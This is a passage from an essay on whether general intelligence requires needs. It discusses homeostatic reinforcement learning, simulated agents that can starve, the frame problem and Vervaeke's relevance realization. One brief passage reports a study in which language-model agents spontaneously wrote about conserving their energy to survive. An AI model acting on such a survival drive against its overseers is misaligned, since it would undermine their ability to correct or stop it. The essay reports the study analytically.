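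Macrine (2026), in *Beyond the Engine*, makes a similar separation. Her "Agency Spectrum" uses three independent axes to describe how a system's abilities are organised, instead of asking whether it is an agent or giving it a single score. She proposes building artificial agents from three connected parts. A Driver generates goals from the system's need to stay viable, an Engine models the world, and an Interface connects the system to its surroundings through sensing and movement. She thinks more processing alone won't create autonomous, goal-directed behaviour, because a bigger Engine does not produce a Driver.

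Macrine describes large language models as "devoid of any intrinsic stake in their own operational survival". She credits them with remarkable reasoning but objects that they lack agency. Barandiaran and Almendros (2024), in *Transforming Agency. On the mode of existence of Large Language Models*, similarly call a language model a "library-that-talks", which has no autonomous agency but can take part in purposeful tasks. Giving a model tools changes this only partly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that an agent gets feedback from the world, for example when it deletes a file and then can't open it, but that it can't yet die or hurt itself in any meaningful sense.

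*Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues, 2022) makes care part of intelligence. It uses "stress" to mean the gap between a system's present condition and its best one. It defines care as concern for relieving stress, and intelligence as the degree of ability to identify and seek that relief. It compares agents by how far the largest goals they can pursue extend in space and time. A bacterium manages the sugar around it. A dog has wider concerns but probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months, while a person can care about what happens after her own death.

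This scale can compare animals with machines whatever they are made of, but it measures the scope of an agent's goals better than its skill at reaching them. The authors discuss the Buddhist vow to help all living beings, and write that making the vow is enough to extend a person's concern from the finite to the infinite. Yet the vow may not make her any better at solving problems. The authors distinguish what an agent cares about from what it can physically affect, but a measure of intelligence also has to include how well the agent does.

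Doctor and colleagues also define stress so broadly that they treat a negative reward in reinforcement learning as equivalent to it. A chess program that gets −1 for losing would then have stress to relieve, although losing doesn't threaten its existence. This broad definition lets them apply the idea to machines, but they no longer distinguish a need from a goal that somebody else has set.

### Bacteria have needs too

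Bacteria meet every condition in the first three steps. They are precarious and adaptive, and information about sugar helps keep them alive. Many can detect around fifty chemicals, including acids and heavy metals, which they avoid. If intelligence is skill in dealing with what matters to a living thing, bacteria must have some.

Doctor and colleagues would accept this, because they think intelligence comes in degrees and has no sharp lower limit. Thompson is more cautious and holds that a single cell makes sense of its world but is not "cognitive", if cognition means being directed at *objects*, which have more to them than a creature perceives at any one moment. A crow that waits for a hawk to come out from behind a tree would seem to meet this condition, unlike a bacterium following a trail of sugar.

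On either view, having needs doesn't make a creature's intelligence general. Counting needs doesn't help much to identify general intelligence, since a bacterium has to find energy, avoid poisons and repair its membrane, and a dandelion has similar needs. A crow differs from both because it can meet its needs in ways that suit the situation, for instance by moving its acorns after another bird has watched it hide them. We can't describe that difference without mentioning memory, learning and planning. A need-based definition that excludes bacteria and dandelions must therefore include some cognitive capacities, even if it explains their value by the needs they serve.

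### Kept alive by others

A mathematician who is paralysed from the neck down can still prove theorems while a ventilator breathes for her and nurses feed her through a tube. Losing everything she knows about prime numbers would not shorten her life. If intelligence were only skill in keeping oneself alive, her mathematics would not count as intelligence, but it clearly does.

Defenders of the argument can reply that she still has a great deal at stake. Her cells are as precarious as anyone's, and she can want the pain to stop or the proof to work. This reply supports the claim that intelligence requires a stake in something, but not the claim that it consists in looking after oneself. Those who define intelligence as people meeting their needs *by their own abilities* would still have to explain why she counts as intelligent. They could perhaps include asking a nurse for help among her abilities,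 but then they would also have to say whether she would still count as intelligent if she lost the power to ask.

When an artificial system depends on human maintenance, Doctor and colleagues suggest that one may want to consider the machine and its maintainer as a single system. By the same reasoning, the mathematician's theorems would be partly the work of the night-shift staff who care for her.

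Tik-Tok, a clockwork man in L. Frank Baum's Oz books, has separate springs for thinking, speaking and moving, and can't wind any of them himself. Kyambadde (2023), in *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, opens with him and later lists self-sufficiency among the conditions for general intelligence. Tik-Tok depends on other people much as the mathematician does, but according to the books he has no feelings, so presumably he doesn't mind when he runs down. Readers can still easily imagine that he thinks. This suggests that the ordinary idea of thinking doesn't include having something at stake, though it isn't evidence that such a machine is possible.

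### Where the standards come from

The conclusion that a system with nothing at stake has no intelligence of its own also depends on how much it matters where the system's standards come from. A judge applies laws that she didn't write, and lawyers can assess her reasoning without knowing why she took the job. The crow didn't choose its standards either, because it inherited its hunger from ancestors that survived. An evolved standard therefore has no obvious advantage over a programmed one, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert deliberately ignore a system's origin and history. A defender of the argument should ask only whether the system has a stake in the standard now.

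Marcus Ma and Shrikanth Narayanan think that it doesn't need one. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, start from five well-known definitions of intelligence, including Legg and Hutter's and Chollet's. They argue that a system with four properties would satisfy all five definitions:

- motivation
- the ability to predict
- an understanding of cause and effect
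- learning from experience

They argue that every property except prediction requires "grounding", a consistent connection between symbols and something outside them, but that none requires a body. For example, an agent can learn about cause and effect on a computer network if its actions there have consistent results.

They still require motivation, but define it only as a ranking of some situations above others and a drive towards the better ones. A human may supply the ranking. They describe survival as "just a difficult and long-spanning goal", and hold that an "uncaring" program that only follows instructions could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. In their main example, a person tells a language model to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The model looks for work online, writes software to sell and compares what each method earns. The person transfers money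 and gets past websites' bot blocks, but the model must come up with all the ideas.

A footnote adds the assumption that energy and computing power are practically free. Somebody else therefore meets all the model's needs, and earning the money is only a goal. Followers of Jonas would object that Ma and Narayanan get their result by choosing definitions that leave out life and needs. That is true, but the argument from life has the same weakness. Its fourth step, that intelligence is skill in dealing with what matters to a living thing, is also a proposed definition, and one can accept the biology without accepting it.

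Survival does differ from most goals, because a crow that fails to find food in January can't try again, as a model that misses its deadline can. But a chess player wouldn't understand chess any better if his opponent threatened to shoot him for losing. He would have a stronger motive to use the understanding he had. The biological argument plausibly explains why animals became intelligent and what their intelligence is for, but it doesn't show that a reasoner must have needs to be intelligent.

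### How the argument applies to the prover and the crow

The theorem prover does nothing to stay in existence, so by this argument it has no intelligence of its own, however many theorems it proves. The intelligence belongs to the people who built it and those who use the proofs. Ma and Narayanan would also deny that it is intelligent, because although it may have a goal, nothing in its description suggests that it understands causes or learns from experience.

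Suppose the prover's owner will delete it if it starts proving the wrong theorems. Scrambling its connection to the requests people type would then shorten its existence. If the viability function depends on whether the program still exists, the mathematical version would count the information in those requests as meaningful, even though the prover hasn't changed and still does nothing to protect itself. To exclude it, Kolchinsky and Wolpert would have to rely on their separate idea of an autonomous agent, which actively maintains itself. Engineers might also make a program's existence precarious on purpose, and *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) treats precariousness as a condition they can build into a program.

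The crow easily qualifies as intelligent because it has to find food and avoid hawks, and it acts on information about both. It would qualify even if it had hatched with all its abilities.

However, raising chicks doesn't fit a measure based on the crow's own survival. A crow that forgot where its nest was would save itself weeks of work and might live longer, so on that measure its knowledge of the nest could have a negative value. Doctor and colleagues can handle this better because they allow an agent to care about relieving the stress of others. Raising chicks counts as one of the crow's own needs only if those needs include whatever it requires to do well as a crow, which can't be determined from how long it lives.

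## Machines built with needs of their own

Someone who believes that intelligence requires a stake in something can try to build a machine that has one. Most attempts start from reinforcement learning and change where the reward comes from. For Legg and Hutter, the reward comes from the environment, and *Reward is enough* takes the reward as given. But how rewarding an animal finds food depends on how hungry it is.

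### Reward as relief

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned this observation into a formula. They describe the body as a list of quantities, such as energy and water, each with an ideal level. These ideal levels make up the *set point*. *Drive* is the distance between the body's present state and the set point, and reward is the fall in drive.

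Suppose a crow's set point is 10 units of energy and 10 of water, and it currently has 4 and 9. Its drive is the straight-line distance to the set point, √(6² + 1²) = 6.08. Three units of food would take the crow to 7 and 9 and reduce its drive to √(3² + 1²) = 3.16, a reward of 2.92. Three units of water would take it to 4 and 12, which is 2 units above its set point for water. Its drive would rise to √(6² + 2²) = 6.32, a reward of −0.24. For a crow with 10 units of energy and 7 of water, the same drink would bring a reward of 3.

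A strong need also makes other needs matter less. One unit of water is worth 1 to a crow that lacks only water, but 0.08 to the hungry crow in the example. Real animals behave like this too. Keramati and Gutkin mention, for example, that hunger suppresses sexual behaviour.

If drive is measured as straight-line distance, three units of food are worth 3 to a crow that lacks only energy, whether it is slightly hungry or starving. This is wrong, because hungrier rats will work harder for food. The general formula has adjustable exponents that can correct this. With one choice of exponents, the drive from a single need is the square of the shortfall, so three units of food are worth 9 to a crow that is 3 units short and 27 to one that is 6 units short.

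Keramati and Gutkin proved that seeking this reward and keeping the body stable are equivalent, as long as later rewards count for less. Suppose a crow with a drive of 6 can reach its set point in two steps, either through a drive of 3 or by first letting its drive rise to 9. Without discounting, both routes bring a total reward of 6, because the extra relief in the second step of the detour offsets the added hunger in the first. If the second reward counts for only 90%, the direct route brings 3 + 0.9 × 3 = 5.7 and the detour brings −3 + 0.9 × 9 = 5.1, so the route with less deprivation brings more reward.

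The proof removes a circularity from theories of learning, which tend to define reward as whatever animals seek and then explain their behavior as seeking reward. A biologist can measure an animal's temperature or glucose without knowing what it finds rewarding.

A learner of this kind can also act before a need arises. In a 1980 experiment, researchers repeatedly gave rats alcohol, which cools the body, after the same cue. Over eight days the rats learned to counteract the cooling. On the ninth day the researchers gave the cue without the alcohol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that learned the same response.

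The formula explains overeating less well. Reviewers for eLife, the journal that published the theory, objected that obesity and drug-taking are clearly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin suggest adding a bonus, unrelated to drive, for very tasty food, which makes their simulated agent settle above its set point. But the theory doesn't predict this bonus, and with enough such additions a theory of needs could fit any behaviour. Keramati and Gutkin also acknowledge that they cannot yet explain social rewards or novelty, and that parents sometimes sacrifice their own stability for their young.

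### A network that adjusts its own learning

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) described an early test of the idea in a neural network in *Need is All You Need*. They complained that earlier "homeostatic" systems regulated arbitrary numbers that designers had labelled homeostatic. They wanted a variable that the network's functioning depended on, and chose its learning rate, which determines how much the network changes after each example. A low rate makes the network slow to adapt when the world changes, while a high rate lets single examples change it too much.

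The network's task was to recognise handwritten digits. The digits 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, and 0 to 4 could lower it. Once every 100 pictures, the network had to either take or leave the digit it was shown. It simulated training on the most recent pictures twice, once at its current rate and once at the rate the digit would produce. If the new rate gave better accuracy, it took the digit.

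Man and colleagues changed the task by swapping labels, so that every picture of a 0 might suddenly count as a "nine" and every 9 as a "zero". They compared the network with needs to two controls, one with a constant learning rate and one whose rate drifted at random, and ran each version 20 times.

When the labels were stable, the constant network was the most accurate, and the needful network was only slightly behind. The gap stayed small up to about 10 label swaps per epoch (one pass through the training pictures). At 500 swaps per epoch, or one every 100 pictures, the constant network's accuracy fell to near chance, while the needful network kept learning. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

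Both sets of pictures are simple, and a constant learning rate is a weak baseline when conditions keep changing. Man and colleagues did not test standard methods that adjust learning automatically, such as Adam. They argue that these methods rely on a record of past errors, which a label swap makes out of date. They may be right, but they would need to run the comparison to show it.

Need is unlikely to explain the result. A simpler program could test a higher and a lower rate on the recent pictures and keep whichever worked best, without any digits to accept or reject. It would probably do at least as well, because it wouldn't have to wait for a digit that moved the rate in the right direction.

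The needful network isn't very vulnerable to its own mistakes either. Man and colleagues compare it to someone who has to tell coffee from beer to regulate how alert they are. But in their pseudocode, a digit's effect depends on how the network classifies it. If the network misreads a 3 as an 8 and takes it, its learning rate goes up, as if beer would wake up anyone who mistook it for coffee. The experiment mainly supports a good rule for tuning a learning rate, although the network does work badly if the rate is wrong, which is at least part of having a need.

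### General intelligence as decisions among needs

In *Computational Concept of the Psyche*, Kolonin and Krykov (2026) define building general intelligence as building a system that makes optimal decisions under uncertainty in a space of its own needs. The system should achieve its goals while keeping threats to its existence low and using energy efficiently. They too distinguish goals, which end once achieved, from needs, which persist.

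In their model, a list of numbers called x, which they compare to a personality, gives the long-term priority of each need. A second list, y, gives the agent's present dissatisfaction with each need. Multiplying the two numbers for a need gives the agent's motivation to satisfy it. Suppose a robot gives energy a priority of 3 and curiosity a priority of 1. If its dissatisfaction is 0.2 for energy and 0.9 for curiosity, its motivations are 0.6 and 0.9, so it explores. When its dissatisfaction with energy reaches 0.8, its motivation for energy is 2.4, so it looks for a socket.

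The reward is the fall in dissatisfaction multiplied by the need's priority. If the robot's need for charge has a priority of 3 and charging reduces its dissatisfaction from 0.8 to 0.3, the reward is 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. A fall from 0.5 to 0 would bring the same reward, and neither reward would change if the robot were also overheating. The model is easier to calculate with than Keramati and Gutkin's, but it doesn't by itself make one urgent need reduce the value of satisfying another.

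Kolonin and Krykov tried a minimal version on a program that played ping-pong against a wall. Its four needs were happiness (a reward for bouncing the ball), avoiding sadness (a punishment for missing it), novelty and expectedness. They varied the priorities of the first two. The program learned to play under all the conditions they tried when reward had the higher priority. With equal priorities, it learned more slowly, and under some conditions it never learned, because punishment made it less likely to try new strategies.

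This result is useful for understanding reward and punishment, but it hardly tests the definition. The program doesn't need anything from the ball, and calling its points "happiness" doesn't make them a need. The experiment also used only one game and didn't compare the program with a learner that lacked needs, so it can't show whether needs make a system more general.

The definition doesn't specify how many needs are enough for general intelligence. A thermostat could make optimal decisions about a single need. Kolonin and Krykov say that a system's level of intelligence depends on the number and complexity of the conditions and goals it handles, but they give no threshold for calling it general.

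### Agents that can starve

Other researchers have built agents that stop working when a variable runs down. In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025), two simulated agents share a world, each with its own energy level. In the simplest version, based on experiments with capuchin monkeys, only one of them can reach food. At each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. If either agent is hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

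In Yoshida and Man's experiments, an agent whose reward depended only on its own energy rarely shared. Letting it see how hungry its partner was made no difference. It shared only when they added half of the partner's drive, or hunger, to its own. In another version, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from outward expressions. The pair lasted about 340 steps when the agent used this estimate only as information, and about 2,800 when the partner's hunger also counted towards its own drive.

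The selfish agent let its partner starve even though this also ended its own run. It was rewarded for reducing its drive, and an agent that has just eaten has no drive left to reduce. Under the formula, the total reward can never exceed the drive at the start, so living longer cannot raise the total for an agent already at its set point. Keramati and Gutkin's proof does not cover this case, because it compares only routes that end at the set point, not those that end in death. A designer who wants an agent to stay alive has to penalise death as well.

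*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* defines drive through expected remaining life, so that drive is highest at death. Its simulated agent starts with a health of 350, which can only go down, and damage does more harm as health falls. The agent can answer or refuse requests from partners, and it can also ask for protection from the current round's wear. Answering reduces health more than refusing does, but some partners protect an agent that answers in the right way.

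The agents learned which way of asking worked with which kind of request. They lived about 1.5 rounds longer, or between 5 and 6%, than a version that ignored wording and the partner's identity. The experiment also compared permanent damage with damage that the researchers undid after every turn. Agents in both versions learned how to ask for protection, but those with permanent damage adjusted their choices slightly more to their health. The difference was about 0.016 on a scale where 1 would mean entirely different choices. It can't be attributed to permanence alone, because the agents whose damage was undone also pursued a different objective, an external score for getting protection.

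These agents behave in richer ways than a digit classifier, but their designers supplied the most important parts. The selfish agent became generous because its designers included its partner's hunger in its reward. The agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* started with a model of its own body that gave it the expected remaining life at each level of health, so it had to learn about its partners but did not have to learn that survival was valuable.

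### A button that satisfies every need

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests what happens when an agent can change its needs directly. The agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. It has three needs that grow over time: to see new views, to grasp things and to open things. It receives a reward for relieving these needs and another for reaching the goal. In half the runs, the agent also has a button that sets all three needs to zero.

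The agent learned the task in 71 of 80 runs without the button and in 2 with it. In a second task, it succeeded in all 20 runs without the button and in none with it.

Solving the task was worth more than pressing the button, so the button's value does not explain the agents' behavior. The three needs start at 0.5 each, and the drive is the sum of their squares, so relief can bring at most 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 in total. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the first task and found a solution worth at least 1.46 in every one. The best strategy was to press the button once or twice and then go to the goal, but the agents failed to learn the task, and their choices stayed close to random.

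Adding the button made an agent with needs learn less reliably than one without needs. With one common training setting, an agent without needs learned the first task in 11 of 20 runs. An agent with needs learned it in all 20, but in only 1 when it also had the button. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, the agent with needs and the button learned the task in all 20 runs.

Metoyer also compared needs that kept growing with needs that the agent could satisfy once and for all. The growing needs should have helped if the return of a need matters, but they didn't. Agents with growing needs typically first solved the task after about 312,000 steps, compared with about 283,000 for the others, a difference well within chance. The benefit had come from the reward for picking up the key and opening the door, which an engineer could provide without mentioning needs.

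Some agents without a button failed in a different way. When their needs grew quickly, they repeatedly picked up and dropped the key, which relieved the need to grasp while the other two needs stayed near their maximum. At one rate of growth, 18 of 20 agents did this. Neglecting the other needs had no consequences for these agents, whereas a crow that kept eating but never drank would soon die.

### When a variable is a need

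To help tell whether a variable is a need or is only called one, a researcher can ignore the reward, let the variable leave its acceptable range, and see whether the agent loses anything besides reward.

*Human-Robot Mutual Learning through Affective-Linguistic Interaction and Differential Outcomes Training* (2024) describes a robot called Reachy with variables for hunger, thirst and curiosity. Reachy finds the variable furthest from its set point and makes a two-syllable sound to express that need to a human carer. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* points out that Reachy loses no abilities when these variables run down.

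The opposite case is a walking robot in *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026). Its training reward includes a term for motor temperature, with a limit of 60°C, alongside terms for speed, balance and smooth movement. The engineers don't call this a need, but the robot may be unable to walk if its motors overheat, so cooling is closer to a real need for it than hunger is for Reachy.

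| System | Variable | What the agent loses if the variable goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reachy | Hunger | Nothing |
| Kolonin and Krykov's player | Happiness | Nothing |
| Metoyer's agent | Need to grasp | Nothing |
| Man and colleagues' network | Learning rate | Accuracy |
| Yoshida and Man's free-moving agents | Energy | Movement, then the run ends |
| *Synthetic Linguistic Agency*'s agent | Health | All further action |
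| Walking robot | Motor temperature | Possibly the use of its motors |

The form of the reward doesn't distinguish these cases. Suppose a robot's set point is platform 4 and its drive is its distance from there. Every step towards the platform then reduces its drive, so catching the 8.15 train looks like a need. In *Cognitive Homeostatic Agents*, Kelkar (2021) accepts this kind of description and proposes treating habits and career goals as variables with a target state, and even raising a hand as a temporary one. This may be convenient for designing a control system, but it removes the distinction between a need and a goal, as does Doctor and colleagues' broad idea of stress.

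Passing the test may still not be enough. Yoshida and Man use "vulnerable" for a body that gets harder to look after as its condition worsens, and in one of their simulated worlds an agent with too little energy can't move until its partner feeds it. But a researcher can restart a simulation after each death, and the network keeps what it has learned, whereas a crow can't learn from its own death. The agent in *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* comes closer to the crow's situation because it learns within a single life, although the researchers could still restore a saved copy.

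Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that a mortal agent must face states from which nobody will reset it. The world must also be able to change its sensors, its means of acting and its way of choosing actions, as an injury can change how an animal sees and moves. For most simulated agents, these parts lie outside the simulated world, so nothing that happens there can change them. On this view, a program could have needs, but giving it an energy counter would not be enough.

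Christov-Moore and colleagues also explain how needs might lead to *general* intelligence. An agent that wants to survive for a long time in a changing world should keep many options open. They measure this by "empowerment", roughly the number of different future states an agent can bring about by its actions. A dead agent has zero empowerment. To keep its empowerment high, they argue, an agent has to learn causes that hold across situations, not just tricks for a single task. This is a proposal for experiments. Bacteria are as much a problem for it as they are for *Reward is enough*.

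A system can also act as if it had needs without having them. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), researchers put language models in a grid world where actions use energy and some squares supply it. The prompt gave the rules but no instruction to survive, and at least one agent wrote about conserving its energy. A model trained on many stories about running out of food could write this whether or not it had needs.

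An engineer could easily give the theorem prover a real need by putting it in a battery-powered robot and teaching the robot to find sockets. If the robot failed to find one, the prover would stop running. But the prover's ability to prove theorems would not change, and the robot would have only one need to meet, while the crow has to balance food, water, warmth, safety and the care of its young. On a need-based definition, the proofs would count towards the robot's intelligence only if they helped it get electricity.

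## How a mind picks out what is relevant

A robot looking for a socket may know many facts about the building, nearly all of them useless for the search. Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) opens with a story about a robot in a similar position, R1, whose only task is to look after itself. R1 learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. It finds the battery on a wagon and pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is also on the wagon. R1 knows this, but it doesn't work out that pulling the wagon out will bring the bomb along.

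Its designers build a second robot that deduces the side effects of its plans. The bomb goes off when this robot has just proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls and is starting to work out how the wheels will turn. A third robot labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant, so that it can ignore the irrelevant ones. Its bomb goes off while it is still sitting outside the room, adding to a list of thousands of implications to ignore.

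All three robots face the *frame problem*, which is how a system can know which of countless facts bear on its task without checking them all. The third robot fails because it has to examine a fact before labeling it irrelevant. R1 needs power to run, but having this need doesn't enable it to identify which facts bear on getting the battery out safely.

### Why checking everything fails

The name comes from a narrower problem that the AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. Early planning programs used theorem proving to deduce the effects of an action from axioms about the situation. Suppose such a program paints a red chair blue and then moves it into the garden. It can't deduce that the chair is still blue, because none of its axioms rule out a change of colour when a chair is moved. A programmer could rule this out by adding a "frame axiom". But with M actions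 and N properties, the program would need almost M × N of these axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains. With 100 actions and 1,000 properties, that is nearly 100,000 axioms about what actions don't change. Logicians have more or less solved this version with rules for treating a property as unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Philosophers borrowed the name for a wider problem, which is harder because facts often matter only in combination. The bomb's position matters to R1 because the bomb is on the wagon, R1 is about to pull the wagon, and things on a wagon move with it. There are roughly n^k / k! groups of k facts among n facts. Suppose a robot knows a million facts and can check a billion groups a second. It can check each fact on its own in a thousandth of a second and every pair in about 8 minutes, but every group of three would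 take about 5 years and every group of four about 1.3 million years.

The obvious remedy is to consider only what is relevant, but relevance depends on the context. In the encyclopedia's example, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It matters that the cup is now within reach of the teapot if the robot is making tea, and that the shelf is now bare if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write separate rules for each context, but the robot would then have to recognise its context, which it could do only by picking out the relevant features. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this a regress of contexts.

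Fast search doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can instantly find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins, but somebody must first decide that the two together are worth looking up. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that anything could turn out to be relevant to anything else, and he compared the frame problem to Hamlet's problem of when to stop thinking.

The theorem prover would face the same difficulty if it had to run a robot. The software that turned each situation into a question for the prover would have to choose which facts to include, so this software would be doing more of the difficult work than it seemed. Adding axioms about relevance would not let the prover make that choice itself. As Dennett reports, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky pointed out that an extra axiom can only add theorems. The prover would still derive all the useless theorems, along with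 statements that they were irrelevant.

### Computers that don't give a damn

Writing about language in 1979, the philosopher John Haugeland said that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers "don't give a damn". He argued that to follow a story, a reader has to see what is at stake for the people in it, and that only someone who also has something at stake can do this. A reader who had never cared what anyone thought of him might not see why a guest who spilled wine on his host went home early.

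Dreyfus reached a similar view through Heidegger. A carpenter halfway through a job reaches for the hammer without noticing its colour. Because of what she is doing, and because being a carpenter matters to her, the situation draws her to the next action and everything else stays in the background. On this account the frame problem doesn't arise for her, because she never has to search through neutral facts about her workshop for the ones that matter. Wheeler (2008), summarising this diagnosis in *Cognition in Context*, says the problem comes partly from assuming that internal representations guide intelligent behaviour.

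In the 1980s and 1990s, the engineer Rodney Brooks took this approach by building robots that reacted directly to their surroundings instead of consulting a stored model of them. Dreyfus approved of the direction but thought the robots avoided the frame problem without solving it, because they responded only to fixed features of their environment. He came to think that a machine would need a body very like a human one, with human needs and pleasures, before things could matter to it as they do to people.

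Dreyfus may well be right about what skilled work is like for the person doing it. But if the hammer's head were loose, the carpenter would put the hammer down, so something in her brain must be registering the hammer's state even when she doesn't notice it. Dennett makes the same point about fetching a midnight snack, which depends on facts nobody thinks about, such as that mayonnaise doesn't dissolve knives. He compares philosophers who describe only the experience of thinking to people who explain a conjuring trick by saying that the magician doesn't really saw the lady in half, without saying how the trick is done.

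Dreyfus also claims both that people don't find what is relevant by applying rules to a list of facts and that finding it requires caring about something. The first claim could be true and the second false, because something that cares about nothing might still learn to find what is relevant, perhaps by practising as the carpenter did.

### Relevance realization

The cognitive scientist John Vervaeke has tried to describe the process behind this skill, and he calls that process *relevance realization*. In *Relevance Realization and the Emerging Framework in Cognitive Science*, Vervaeke, Lillicrap and Richards (2012) argue that explaining relevance realization is a problem throughout cognitive science, and that it is becoming the criterion for what counts as cognitive.

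Vervaeke doesn't think there can be a scientific theory of relevance itself, because relevant things have nothing in common. A hawk, a closed road and a comma can all be relevant to someone, but studying one doesn't help explain the others. His lecture *Ep. 31 Awakening from the Meaning Crisis* makes a comparison with Darwin, who could explain how animals come to fit their surroundings even though no single trait makes every animal fit. Thick fur, for example, helps in the Arctic but harms in the desert. Vervaeke wants to explain in the same way how a creature's thinking comes to fit its situation.

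His explanation relies on trade-offs, which Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, summarise. (Vervaeke is one of the five authors.) The crow can illustrate them:

- **Generality against specialisation.** It can flee from every large moving shape, or learn to tell hawks from cows and tractors.
- **Exploiting against exploring.** It can return to a tree where it has found acorns, or look for a better one.
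- **Focusing against diversifying.** It can watch one hawk closely, or divide its attention between the hawk, its chicks and the ground.

A trade-off between efficiency and resilience underlies all three. According to a listener's notes on *Ep. 31*, special-purpose machinery is inefficient because it is often idle, but it helps when something happens that general-purpose machinery can't handle.

No fixed balance between simple and detailed rules would work. A crow with a very simple rule misses real differences between shapes, while one with a very detailed rule might learn to fear hawks only on cloudy mornings. The right balance depends on a territory the crow may not have seen yet, so *Rationality and relevance realization* argues that nobody can optimise these trade-offs in advance.

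Vervaeke's solution is *opponent processing*, in which two processes pull in opposite directions and the balance between them keeps shifting. For example, one set of nerves speeds up the heart and another slows it down. Suppose the crow finds ten acorns an hour at a familiar tree, while other trees yield six on average. At first, the pull to stay is stronger. Once the familiar tree's yield falls to four, the pull to explore is stronger, and the crow moves on without having considered every tree in the wood.

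Vervaeke treats this process as the core of general intelligence because so many abilities seem to need it. Notes on another lecture, *Ep. 29*, mention judging similarity, communicating, acting in an environment and holding things in working memory. To judge whether a teaspoon and a lighthouse are alike, for example, a person has to ignore most of what they share, such as being smaller than a country. If one process selects what is relevant in all these cases, that would help explain why intelligence carries over from one field to another.

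But tasks can share a requirement without sharing a mechanism. Cooking, carpentry and surgery all involve cutting, yet they use different tools. Godfrey Thomson made a similar objection to Spearman's g.

The theory also leaves open whether general intelligence should be defined by cognitive capacities or by the satisfaction of needs. The ability to pick out what is relevant to any goal would be one more cognitive capacity. The theory would lead to a need-based definition only if what is relevant had to be relevant to the system's own needs, and Jaeger and colleagues think it does. They object that the trade-off account takes an agent's goals for granted.

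### The argument that no algorithm can do it

Jaeger and colleagues argue that an algorithm can't fully capture relevance realization. An algorithm, they say, works in a "small world", where rules define every possible problem. In chess, the rules specify what the pieces can do and what counts as winning. A living thing is in a "large world", where nobody could list in advance everything that might matter to a crow, or every way of dividing a wood into features. Because relevant things have no property in common, no general rule picks them out. A program could search for the best set of features to consider, but choosing which sets to search is another problem of the same kind, and so on without end.

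Organisms can still pick out what is relevant. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that this process, relevance realization, isn't wholly algorithmic. They accept that a computer can imitate parts of it, but argue that no computer model can completely capture the behaviour of organisms. They compare this limit with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic cannot prove some true statements.

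They also argue that things are relevant only to a being that wants something, and they agree with Jonas's followers that only living things can want anything. *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) likewise concludes that an algorithm cannot want or need anything because it is not alive. On this view, computers never face the problem of relevance, because nothing is relevant to them.

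The regress has to stop in organisms too, and evolution seems to stop it. Jaeger and colleagues describe a bacterium's behaviour as an evolved habit with little flexibility. Its receptors limit what it can detect, and a beginner could program its rule for following sugar. They would answer that natural selection produced the bacterium's rule, whereas a programmer has to supply the computer's, but this difference in origin doesn't show that the bacterium's rule isn't an algorithm. Training might likewise stop the regress in a machine.

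The word "completely" also weakens the conclusion. Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent the prover from proving every theorem someone gives it. Similarly, a machine could miss some relevant facts and still miss fewer than people do. Dennett notes that people planning how to move a piano often discover halfway through that they have overlooked something obvious.

*Closing the Loop* (2024) accepts that relevance realization isn't fully algorithmic in the usual sense, but objects that Jaeger and colleagues equate computation with Turing machines and ignore unconventional kinds of computation. This objection doesn't support the case for current AI, which runs on conventional computers. Experiments can partly settle whether conventional computers can pick out relevant facts well enough.

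### What language models find

In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, Oka (2025) asked 13 models to act as a city guide. Oka listed ten facts in the prompt, including that mimosas were in bloom, that a building might collapse and that trains were running late, and asked which affected the route to the library. The prompt then added that a path was closed and that the visitor wanted to take a train to a museum afterwards, which made the delays relevant. Several commercial models scored consistently well, while the results of the smaller open models varied.

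But Oka had already narrowed the world down to ten facts, which have only 1,024 possible combinations. *Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) sets the harder problem of working out how many people Dracula kills on his voyage to England and during his stay there. Bram Stoker's *Dracula* consists of letters, diaries, newspaper cuttings and other documents. One cutting reports an unidentified corpse tied to a ship's wheel. The corpse seems to have nothing to do with Dracula until the reader learns from the ship's log that the captain planned to tie his hands to the wheel, and connects a strange man on board with descriptions of Dracula elsewhere.

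Their program, R3CON, uses a language model to summarise what each document contributes to the question. The model then rereads each document alongside the summaries of the others, so that it can reinterpret the cutting in light of the log. R3CON found all 13 victims, and nine other systems did not. Most of those systems used the same language model, so having seen the novel in training was evidently not enough to find them all.

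R3CON scored 71% on CorpusQA, a test whose questions each draw on hundreds of documents, but only 53% without the step that extracts what is relevant. Theologitis and colleagues based its design on Vervaeke's theory, and they cite Jaeger and colleagues for the idea that relevance emerges through continued interaction with one's surroundings. An ordinary computer can evidently carry out a useful part of the process that Jaeger and colleagues consider impossible to compute in full.

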